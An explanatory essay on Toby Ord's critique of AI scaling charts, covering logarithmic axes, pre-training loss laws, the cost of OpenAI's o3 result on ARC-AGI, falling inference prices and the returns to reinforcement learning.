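# Toby Ord on reading AI scaling charts: logarithmic axes and the cost of inference

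## Logarithmic axes and the pre-training scaling law

A scaling chart plots an AI system's performance against the resources that went into it. These are usually measured as compute, the processing used to train or run a model, which is often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). AI companies publish such charts with new models and research papers, often to suggest that more spending will bring further gains. The compute axis is typically logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, commonly ten.

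Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that many readers misjudge these charts because a logarithmic axis makes fast-rising costs easy to overlook. Ord is best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future. He made the case in a series of essays and in an interview with Rob Wiblin on 23 May 2025, released that June on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. *The Scaling Paradox*, which the research organisation Forethought released in January 2025, is mainly about training language models. *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* discusses how OpenAI's o3 model scored on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses the consequences for policy. *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, and *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines data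 from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

### Training costs and running costs

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. This produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer.

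Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee then spends on a job. A model that answers immediately is like an employee who has to dictate a client's report in one go. With ten or a hundred times as many tokens, the model can draft, criticise and revise its answer, and show the user only the final version. Using more tokens per answer to get better results is called inference scaling.

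Training is a one-off cost. If a training run costs $100 million, it adds ten cents to each answer when the model gives a billion answers, and one cent when it gives ten billion. An extra dollar of inference per answer stays a dollar however many customers there are. The two costs are not fully separate, because more pre-training usually goes with a larger model, which costs more to run. In the interview, Ord estimates that a developer who uses inference to match the gain from a tenfold increase in pre-training must pay ten times as much for every use. He puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at roughly a hundredfold increase, so using inference to match two such steps would make every use 10,000 times more expensive.

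### How a logarithmic axis changes a line

The most familiar logarithmic chart is probably that of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Its vertical axis is logarithmic. Ord is concerned with charts that have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which he calls log-x charts. The table gives four evenly spaced points on a chart of each kind, and each set forms a straight line. The test scores are invented.

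| Point | Moore's law: years elapsed | Transistors (start = 1) | Log-x chart: compute (start = 1) | Test score | Extra compute per added point of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 10 | 40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,024 | 100 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 32,768 | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |

Someone who reads the Moore's law line as steady growth badly underestimates it. The line climbs by the same height each decade, but the first decade adds 31 units and the third adds 31,744. The log-x line leads readers to overestimate growth instead. The score rises by 20 at every step, but each step costs ten times as much as the last, so a point of score near the top costs a hundred times what it cost near the bottom. On an ordinary horizontal axis, the first three points would fall in the left-hand tenth of the chart, followed by a long, nearly flat stretch.

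Using a logarithmic axis isn't dishonest, and it is often the only practical way to fit a millionfold range on a page. But the straight line makes the rate of return look constant when it is falling rapidly.

### The 2020 scaling law

The chart that did most to make scale the industry's strategy has two logarithmic axes. For OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They plotted loss separately against compute, the quantity of training data and the number of parameters, and each time the points fell close to a straight line. On a log-log chart, a straight line means a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to the other raised to a fixed power.

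Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that readers can learn almost nothing more from the look of these charts. The plotting software stretched each one so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes the visible slope uninformative. The useful information is in the numbers along the axes, where compute, data and parameters each range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while loss covers only about half of one.

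The formula for compute is

L = k × C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss, C the compute and k a constant. To halve L, a developer must multiply C by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about 1.05 million. The plotted line agrees: loss falls from about 6 to about 3 as compute rises from 10^(−7) to 10^(−1) in the chart's units. Those units are petaflop/s-days, of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP each, so it is possible to say where further halvings would lie if the formula held. The next one, from 3 to 1.5, would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which falls between Ord's figures for GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) and GPT-4 (2 × 10^25). The one after that would take about 9 × 10^30, more than 400,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Ord said in the interview that after one more halving "probably it's game over", and on this formula that seems fair.

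Ord also inverts the law to show the resources needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Ord thinks few computer scientists would call a problem with a 20th power tractable. They often count a problem as intractable only when the resources it needs grow exponentially, which would make any power law tractable, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3.

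An obvious objection is that algorithms are improving too. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute had been growing fourfold a year while algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, which together make twelvefold annual growth in "effective" compute. He answers that such improvements lower the constant k but leave the exponent unchanged, so every result takes two thirds less compute, but each halving of the loss still takes a million times more compute than the last. That is too simple if some improvements save more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. Applied to the 2020 law, these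 figures reduce the 20th power to about the 18th, so halving the loss takes about 260,000 times the compute. Changing the curve substantially would require several such techniques whose effects add together.

Ord concludes that AI progress has been impressive over time but poor per unit of resource. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and the predictability was very valuable to companies that could afford to spend more. In 2020 the largest training runs cost little compared with what a big company could afford, so a developer could use far more compute for a small reduction in loss and still benefit. Ord adds that a model's real-world value may grow much faster than its technical scores. If revenue rises steeply enough with quality, each training run can pay for the next until power, chips or data run out.

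### What a halving of loss is worth

The arithmetic behind the "million times" figure is correct for a particular vertical axis, but how bad the figure sounds depends on what loss measures. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss. The model reads "I really like" and gives some probability to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token, and averaging this over every token in the test text gives the overall loss, measured in nats. Loss is therefore already a logarithm, and the vertical axis of the 2020 chart takes its logarithm again.

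Undoing the first logarithm gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When loss falls from 6 nats to 3, perplexity falls from about 403 to 20, and the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore halves the loss and improves perplexity twentyfold. A twentyfold improvement is still a steeply diminishing return, but it is much less bleak than a twofold one.

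The 2020 formula has another peculiarity, which is that loss falls towards zero if compute grows without limit. Real text cannot be perfectly predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained. Their fitted formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

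where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data.

Ord argues that Chinchilla makes scaling look worse, if anything. He notes that the paper's curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on a log-log chart, so loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts. A floor on loss produces this bend. Ord is right about total loss and could have made the point more strongly, because a model at 3 nats can never reach 1.5 when the floor is 1.69.

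Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes roughly 90 times the compute. This figure is calculated from the published constants and appears in neither Ord's essay nor the Chinchilla paper. When a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the gap above the floor shrinks in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154, so halving it takes about 2^6.5 times the compute. The constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) re-estimated them from the Chinchilla paper's plotted data and found a higher floor, 1.82, and slightly larger exponents, which reduce the figure to about 50-fold.

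The millionfold figure is the increase in compute needed to halve total loss under the 2020 law, while the ninetyfold figure is the increase needed to halve only the loss above the Chinchilla floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.69, one nat above that floor. Ninety times the compute reduces its loss to 2.19, a 19 per cent cut in the total. The 2020 law predicts a 20 per cent cut for the same increase, so the two laws agree closely at this scale about how much compute reduces loss.

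There is a good argument for measuring loss from the floor. If the floor is unpredictability in the text itself, no predictor could remove it, so it makes little sense to hold it against the model. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and that in any other field people would expect a perceptible improvement from such an increase. On the Chinchilla fit, each such step would have closed nearly half of the remaining gap to the floor. Each further halving of the gap still multiplies the compute required by 90, so Ord's point about diminishing returns holds, although his figure of a million holds up less well.

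However, the floor is an extrapolation that nobody has observed, and none of these axes measures ability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but does not rise and fall in step with it. The same drop in loss may bring a trivial gain at one point on the curve and a large one at another. Ord allows for this when he remarks that real-world value may scale better than loss. The scaling law is therefore a weak guide to whether the money was well spent.

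### Whether pre-training stalled

By May 2025 Ord thought that pre-training was faltering in practice as well. He told Wiblin that the curve seemed to have "kinked" between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a model with about ten times GPT-4's compute. He had no loss figures, so he relied on press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with the larger model. He also cited OpenAI's decisions to launch GPT-4.5 quietly, not to call it a frontier model and to announce its retirement soon afterwards. Ord said that the change was hard to measure and that not everyone agreed.

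Eighteen months later OpenAI supplied the figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pre-training loss in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to use loss as a common measure for agreeing limits on how fast they advance. The test text is OpenAI's own computer code. According to the German news site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, is below 0.8 for current models, and stands at about 0.76 for a newer one. (The values are far lower than those of the 2020 chart partly because code is easier to predict than prose.)

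Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Ord's reading fits the period he was describing fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Ord's reading was wrong about what came next, since loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has fallen quickly since. Raschka goes further and maintains that pre-training never plateaued,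 but had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention.

The reason for the change of pace is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, thinks the bend has a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity all at once. The user treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Ord's figures lend it some support. At the 2020 exponent, twelvefold annual growth in effective compute would cut loss by about 12 per cent a year, or roughly 0.1 from GPT-4's level. OpenAI's progress was about a fifth of that rate before February 2026 and about one and a half times that rate afterwards, as one would expect if the company fell behind the trend and then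 caught up. The comparison is rough, because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI's measurements come from code.

Part of the bend may also not be real. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but grants that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. It also raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide some real improvement in the years that look flat.

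Even if the acceleration is genuine, it bears on only half of Ord's verdict, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against calendar time. A steeper fall in loss per year is progress over time, which Ord always called impressive, but the chart doesn't show how much compute each step took. Raschka asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether loss now falls more for a given increase in compute.

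The record does strengthen Ord's suggestion that a model's value may improve more than the fall in its loss implies. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token only from about 40 to about 47 per cent. But according to Pachocki, as relayed by KIberblick, when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go on this data. If the limit is close, a small drop in total loss could be a large share of the loss that could still be removed, as in the Chinchilla calculation.

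Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in a reply to Pachocki, that loss does not measure the effect of anything done after pre-training. That effect can be large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He estimated that, at a fixed loss, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the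 leading companies' closed models.

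## OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI and what it cost

o3 owed much of its advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, but its most famous scores also depended on how much computing it did while answering. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy but language models had mostly failed.

### The chart of December 2024

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles draw on basic knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 puzzles from a "semi-private" set. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, this set exists because testing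 a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, and the organisers did not want to expose their fully private set.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent at a lower compute setting and 87.5 per cent at a higher one. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. The accompanying chart plotted score against cost per puzzle, with cost on a logarithmic axis. Versions of o1, some only months old, scored from about 8 to 32 per cent. The two o3 points were far higher, near the scores of human test-takers, and many people concluded that OpenAI had more or less solved the benchmark in a few months.

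Ord disputes this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The o3 points are also much further to the right. At its low setting o3 used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and at its high setting more than a thousand times. The two models were never run at the same cost, so the chart doesn't compare them on equal terms. Ord estimated that the high setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

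The o3 points were also labelled "tuned". OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, which would be 300 of the 400. Those puzzles are meant to teach test-takers the format, so using them broke no rule, but the o1 models on the chart had not been prepared in the same way. ARC Prize had not tested an untuned o3 and could not say how much the training contributed.

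### What the high setting did

OpenAI chose the two settings: o3 made six attempts at each puzzle at the low one and 1,024 at the high one. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the attempts were independent, that each was about as long as a 50-page paper, and that the system then submitted the most common answer. He compared the total output for one puzzle to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

ARC Prize's token counts fit that description. The high setting used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million each, and the low setting used 335,000 each. Both work out to about 55,000 tokens per attempt. So on the high setting o3 made about 170 times as many attempts, rather than reasoning for longer on each one, and this raised the score by 12 points.

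Voting over more attempts helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which helps to explain the small gain. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and gives no particular wrong answer in more than 20 per cent. A vote over six attempts might still pick a wrong answer, but a vote over a thousand will almost certainly pick the right one. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

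ARC Prize gave a more flattering account of o3. It speculated that the model searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising. It called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 there. But the same post also noted that a large ensemble of cheap competition entries had reached 81 per cent on the private puzzles.

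### Whether o3 was better than o1

In the interview, Wiblin said the chart was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1, and that o3 might lie on exactly the trend expected from giving o1 more time. Ord was more careful in his essay. When he joined the points for each group of models, they seemed to follow different lines. The full o1 model seemed to cost about a third as much as the preview versions for the same score, and o3 seemed to improve performance per dollar further. Ord thought the public data were only weak evidence of this, because both lines must flatten somewhere and o1's might already have done so.

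Evidence from four months later supports the essay's version. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. These scores were well short of 88 per cent, but the medium score was about 20 points better than o1's. ARC Prize noted that ordinary models reasoning in a single chain of thought had topped out at around 30 per cent. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles, though some had probably reached it through the public internet. Medium effort cost $2.52 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2 set, so o3 did not need thousands of dollars of inference to beat o1.

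The drop from the preview's 88 per cent to the released o3's 53 per cent mixes the effects of training, compute and model. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had adapted for chat and images, and OpenAI did not offer the preview's level of compute. At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier. Ord suspected that training on the puzzles accounted for quite a bit of the drop, and he called the episode a problem of "truth in advertising". Buyers had seen the preview's score and had to work out for themselves that the product could not match it.

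### What a better chart would show

Ord used *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) to see what inference scaling looks like without any clever techniques. In that paper, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This method is practical where a computer can easily check the answers. Between about 20 and 80 per cent, the share of problems solved rose in a nearly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

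A little arithmetic shows why repetition produces that line. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving on each try needs about 7 tries for an even chance of success. One with a 1 per cent chance needs about 70, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance about 700. If a benchmark has similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems. Brute force would therefore produce a straight line on a log-x chart, so such a line cannot by itself show that a model reasons well. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but the published data weren't enough to tell. The same is true of o3, because nobody published a run of o1 with 1,024 votes to compare it with.

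Ord asks developers to publish whole curves, with the old and new models tested over overlapping ranges of cost. Moving a curve to the left only makes each score cheaper by a constant factor, which computer scientists don't usually count as great progress when costs grow exponentially. A higher plateau would be more impressive, for instance if earlier systems levelled off at 40 per cent and the new one at 80. A steeper slope would also be more impressive, and Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Pruning roughly halves the exponent in the amount of compute the search needs, so at best the program can look twice as many moves ahead with the same compute.

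The chart should also include lines for brute force and for people. Ord points to a METR chart of performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed, where the human line climbs more steeply than the AI models' lines.

ARC Prize's later charts meet several of these requests. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for a newer benchmark of interactive games, plots each model's results against cost and joins the results at different reasoning levels into a curve. It leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, so something like o3's high setting would not appear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds a human baseline, comparing the number of actions the model and people needed to finish each level.

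Ord ends the essay by suggesting that companies that omit all this may not want readers to know how well their inference scales. In the interview he was more charitable, saying that companies are seldom trying to deceive and are "somewhat confused by their charts". Wiblin put more weight on commercial pressure, noting that the labs are research groups that also have a communications arm and investors to impress. The charitable reading is easier to accept for this chart, because ARC Prize published the attempts, tokens and estimated costs beside the scores and said that hiring a person was cheaper. But OpenAI picked the settings, and Ord presumes that it had an internal version of the chart with overlapping ranges.

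### Why estimates of the cost differ tenfold

Ord's essay gives a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle for the high setting, while the figure in the interview is "tens of thousands of dollars". Both are defensible because OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no market price, and ARC Prize multiplied a fixed number of tokens by whichever price seemed closest at the time.

Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original bill for the 400 public puzzles at the low setting as $6,677. This covered 111 million tokens, at $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which made the bill ten times larger. In December 2025 it switched again to the price of o3-pro.

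| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle at 57 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 |

(The first two costs are calculated from the token counts. ARC Prize's page still has the March price in one row, which makes the low setting look dearer on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones.)

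### The forecast and its outcome

Ord treated the o3 result as a preview of the future and tried to estimate how many years ahead it was. According to Epoch AI, better algorithms were cutting costs threefold each year. Compute was also getting about 1.4 times cheaper annually, so overall costs would fall roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years, since 4^5 is 1,024, so the chart showed what would be affordable around 2030. Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat 88 per cent at human cost in less than six years, though he said "I do think we're talking years". ARC Prize was less specific but more optimistic, and told readers to plan for AI to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

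The cost of high scores on ARC-AGI fell sharply over about fourteen months. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent for 49 cents a puzzle in November 2025. On 11 December, Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves SOTA on ARC-AGI with 390X Efficiency Boost* (2025) relayed ARC Prize's announcement that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent at about a 390th of the estimated cost of o3. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (2026), and the model reportedly reached 98 per cent for 52 cents a puzzle.

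| System | Date | Score on the original ARC-AGI | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 76% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 88% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% (reported) | $0.52 (reported) |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so GPT-5.2 Pro missed Ord's condition by a factor of about two and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it easily. Ord's "less than six years" was correct, but the fourfold annual rate behind it was much too low. At that rate, the nearly 9,000-fold fall from $4,560 to 52 cents would have taken six and a half years. Even from the lowest estimate of o3's cost, the fall is more than 6,000-fold. By the time of the interview, Ord was saying that the preview showed what might be possible "maybe a year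 or more" ahead, which was a much more accurate estimate.

### Why the price fell so fast

Much of the error probably comes from the starting point. The low setting cost $27 and scored 76 per cent, and raising the score to 88 per cent took 170 times as many attempts. A somewhat better model that could reach 88 per cent without voting over so many attempts would avoid most of that expense. An S-curve is nearly flat near the top, so a model that scores slightly higher at each cost can reach the same score for far less money. The cost of reaching 76 per cent is a fairer test, since o3 needed only six attempts to get there. That cost fell about 55-fold in eleven months, which is still much faster than fourfold a year but far less than 390-fold.

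Ord's rate also came from the history of training, and he had warned that inference might behave differently. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's later writing, lists several ways a fixed result gets cheaper to produce. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning (distillation), make each token cheaper with better software and chips, and train models to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27 per cent right in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

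Training aimed at the benchmark could also be part of the explanation. The puzzles' format has been public since 2019, and high scores bring publicity. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq added its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2 and reached 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against 60 per cent for the average human test-taker. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other work.

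There are reasons to doubt that this explains most of the fall. The o3 preview had also been trained on the puzzles, so the starting price already included some of the benefit. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, from below 3 per cent for the released o3 to 77 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Memorising answers to the older puzzles could not have caused that rise, although heavy practice on the format might have helped. Nobody can accurately measure how much this training contributed without a version of each model that had never seen such puzzles.

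Other benchmarks offer a rough check. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was new and 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The price of 76 per cent on ARC-AGI fell at an annual rate of nearly 80-fold, so it looks ordinary for a newly reached score. The price of 88 per cent looks extreme, as one would expect if the mass vote had inflated it. (The agreement depends on pricing the preview at $80 per million tokens, and the other benchmarks may suffer from targeted training as well.)

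At 13-fold a year, Ord's thousandfold gap would close in about 2.7 years instead of five.

### The price of the newest capability

These figures all describe the falling price of something AI could already do. They do not imply that the best available model gets cheaper to use, a distinction Epoch AI makes in its reply to Ord. If a complex job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold annual fall brings the price to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Meanwhile, a newer model may be doing a harder job for $50,000. The price of a fixed result can fall even faster. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

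Buyers who keep moving to newer models may see little of this saving. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated that price at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's twofold annual decline is much slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline, probably in large part because Zhu tracks prices across the market while they look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

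The estimated rate of price change also depends on which benchmarks are used. When Zhu left out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate moved by 0.49 log points a year. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly than the price of achieving a given benchmark score.

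Ord's remaining objection, made in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that people treat further tenfold cost reductions as "manna from heaven", when costs must eventually reach a floor that nobody has located. Costs on ARC-AGI went through almost four such reductions in fourteen months without reaching a floor. A capability that starts out costing far more than human labour could still stay too expensive to use if its price stops falling early.

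## OpenAI's o1 charts and the returns to reinforcement learning

High running costs would matter less if developers could get the same gains from more training, which they pay for only once. Ord judges whether they can mainly from two charts that OpenAI published three months before the o3 result.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. Two side-by-side charts plot o1's accuracy, measured as the share of problems solved in a single attempt, on AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) in the left chart and with the compute used while answering in the right chart. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and unnumbered. OpenAI wrote that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute, and that the limits on scaling this approach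 differ substantially from those on pre-training.

### Comparing the slopes

The dots in each chart lie close to a straight line, but the inference line is steeper. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads both horizontal axes as covering almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more RL raises it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in RL therefore adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference. Because the axes are logarithmic, half the slope means the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. Likewise, using ten times the RL compute improves the score about as much as using three times the inference compute.

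A chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3 extends the RL line. It covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3. Over this 10,000-fold range, the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, it most likely shows RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could hardly have scored 25 per cent on AIME.

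Ord's readings roughly support his round figure of 10,000. They give about 4,300 for the o1 chart and 7,400 for the o3 chart if the trends are treated as straight lines. The estimates are about 11,000 and 4,500 if the trends are treated as S-curves that level off at 0 and 100 per cent.

Ord also found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. He would expect these gaps if each model had ten times the RL of its predecessor. OpenAI has said this is true of o3, but Ord assumes it for GPT-5. Newer models also improve for reasons unrelated to RL, so RL would have contributed even less than the gaps suggest.

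Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that matching a GPT-sized step, meaning a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, takes roughly 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching that step takes a million times more RL. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is fragile because an error in either ratio changes the exponent. If 100 times more inference were enough, the RL figure would fall to 10,000.

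### Why early RL was cheap

Poor returns to RL mattered little while RL was a tiny part of training compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute affects the total.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Total multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
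| 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI used about 9 per cent more training compute to get an improvement that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. The true shares are unknown, and estimates for other models vary. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports an estimate of about 20 per cent for R1, a related DeepSeek model.

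In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He thought one more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but expected that to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of that size, and using five years of the world's electricity to run them.

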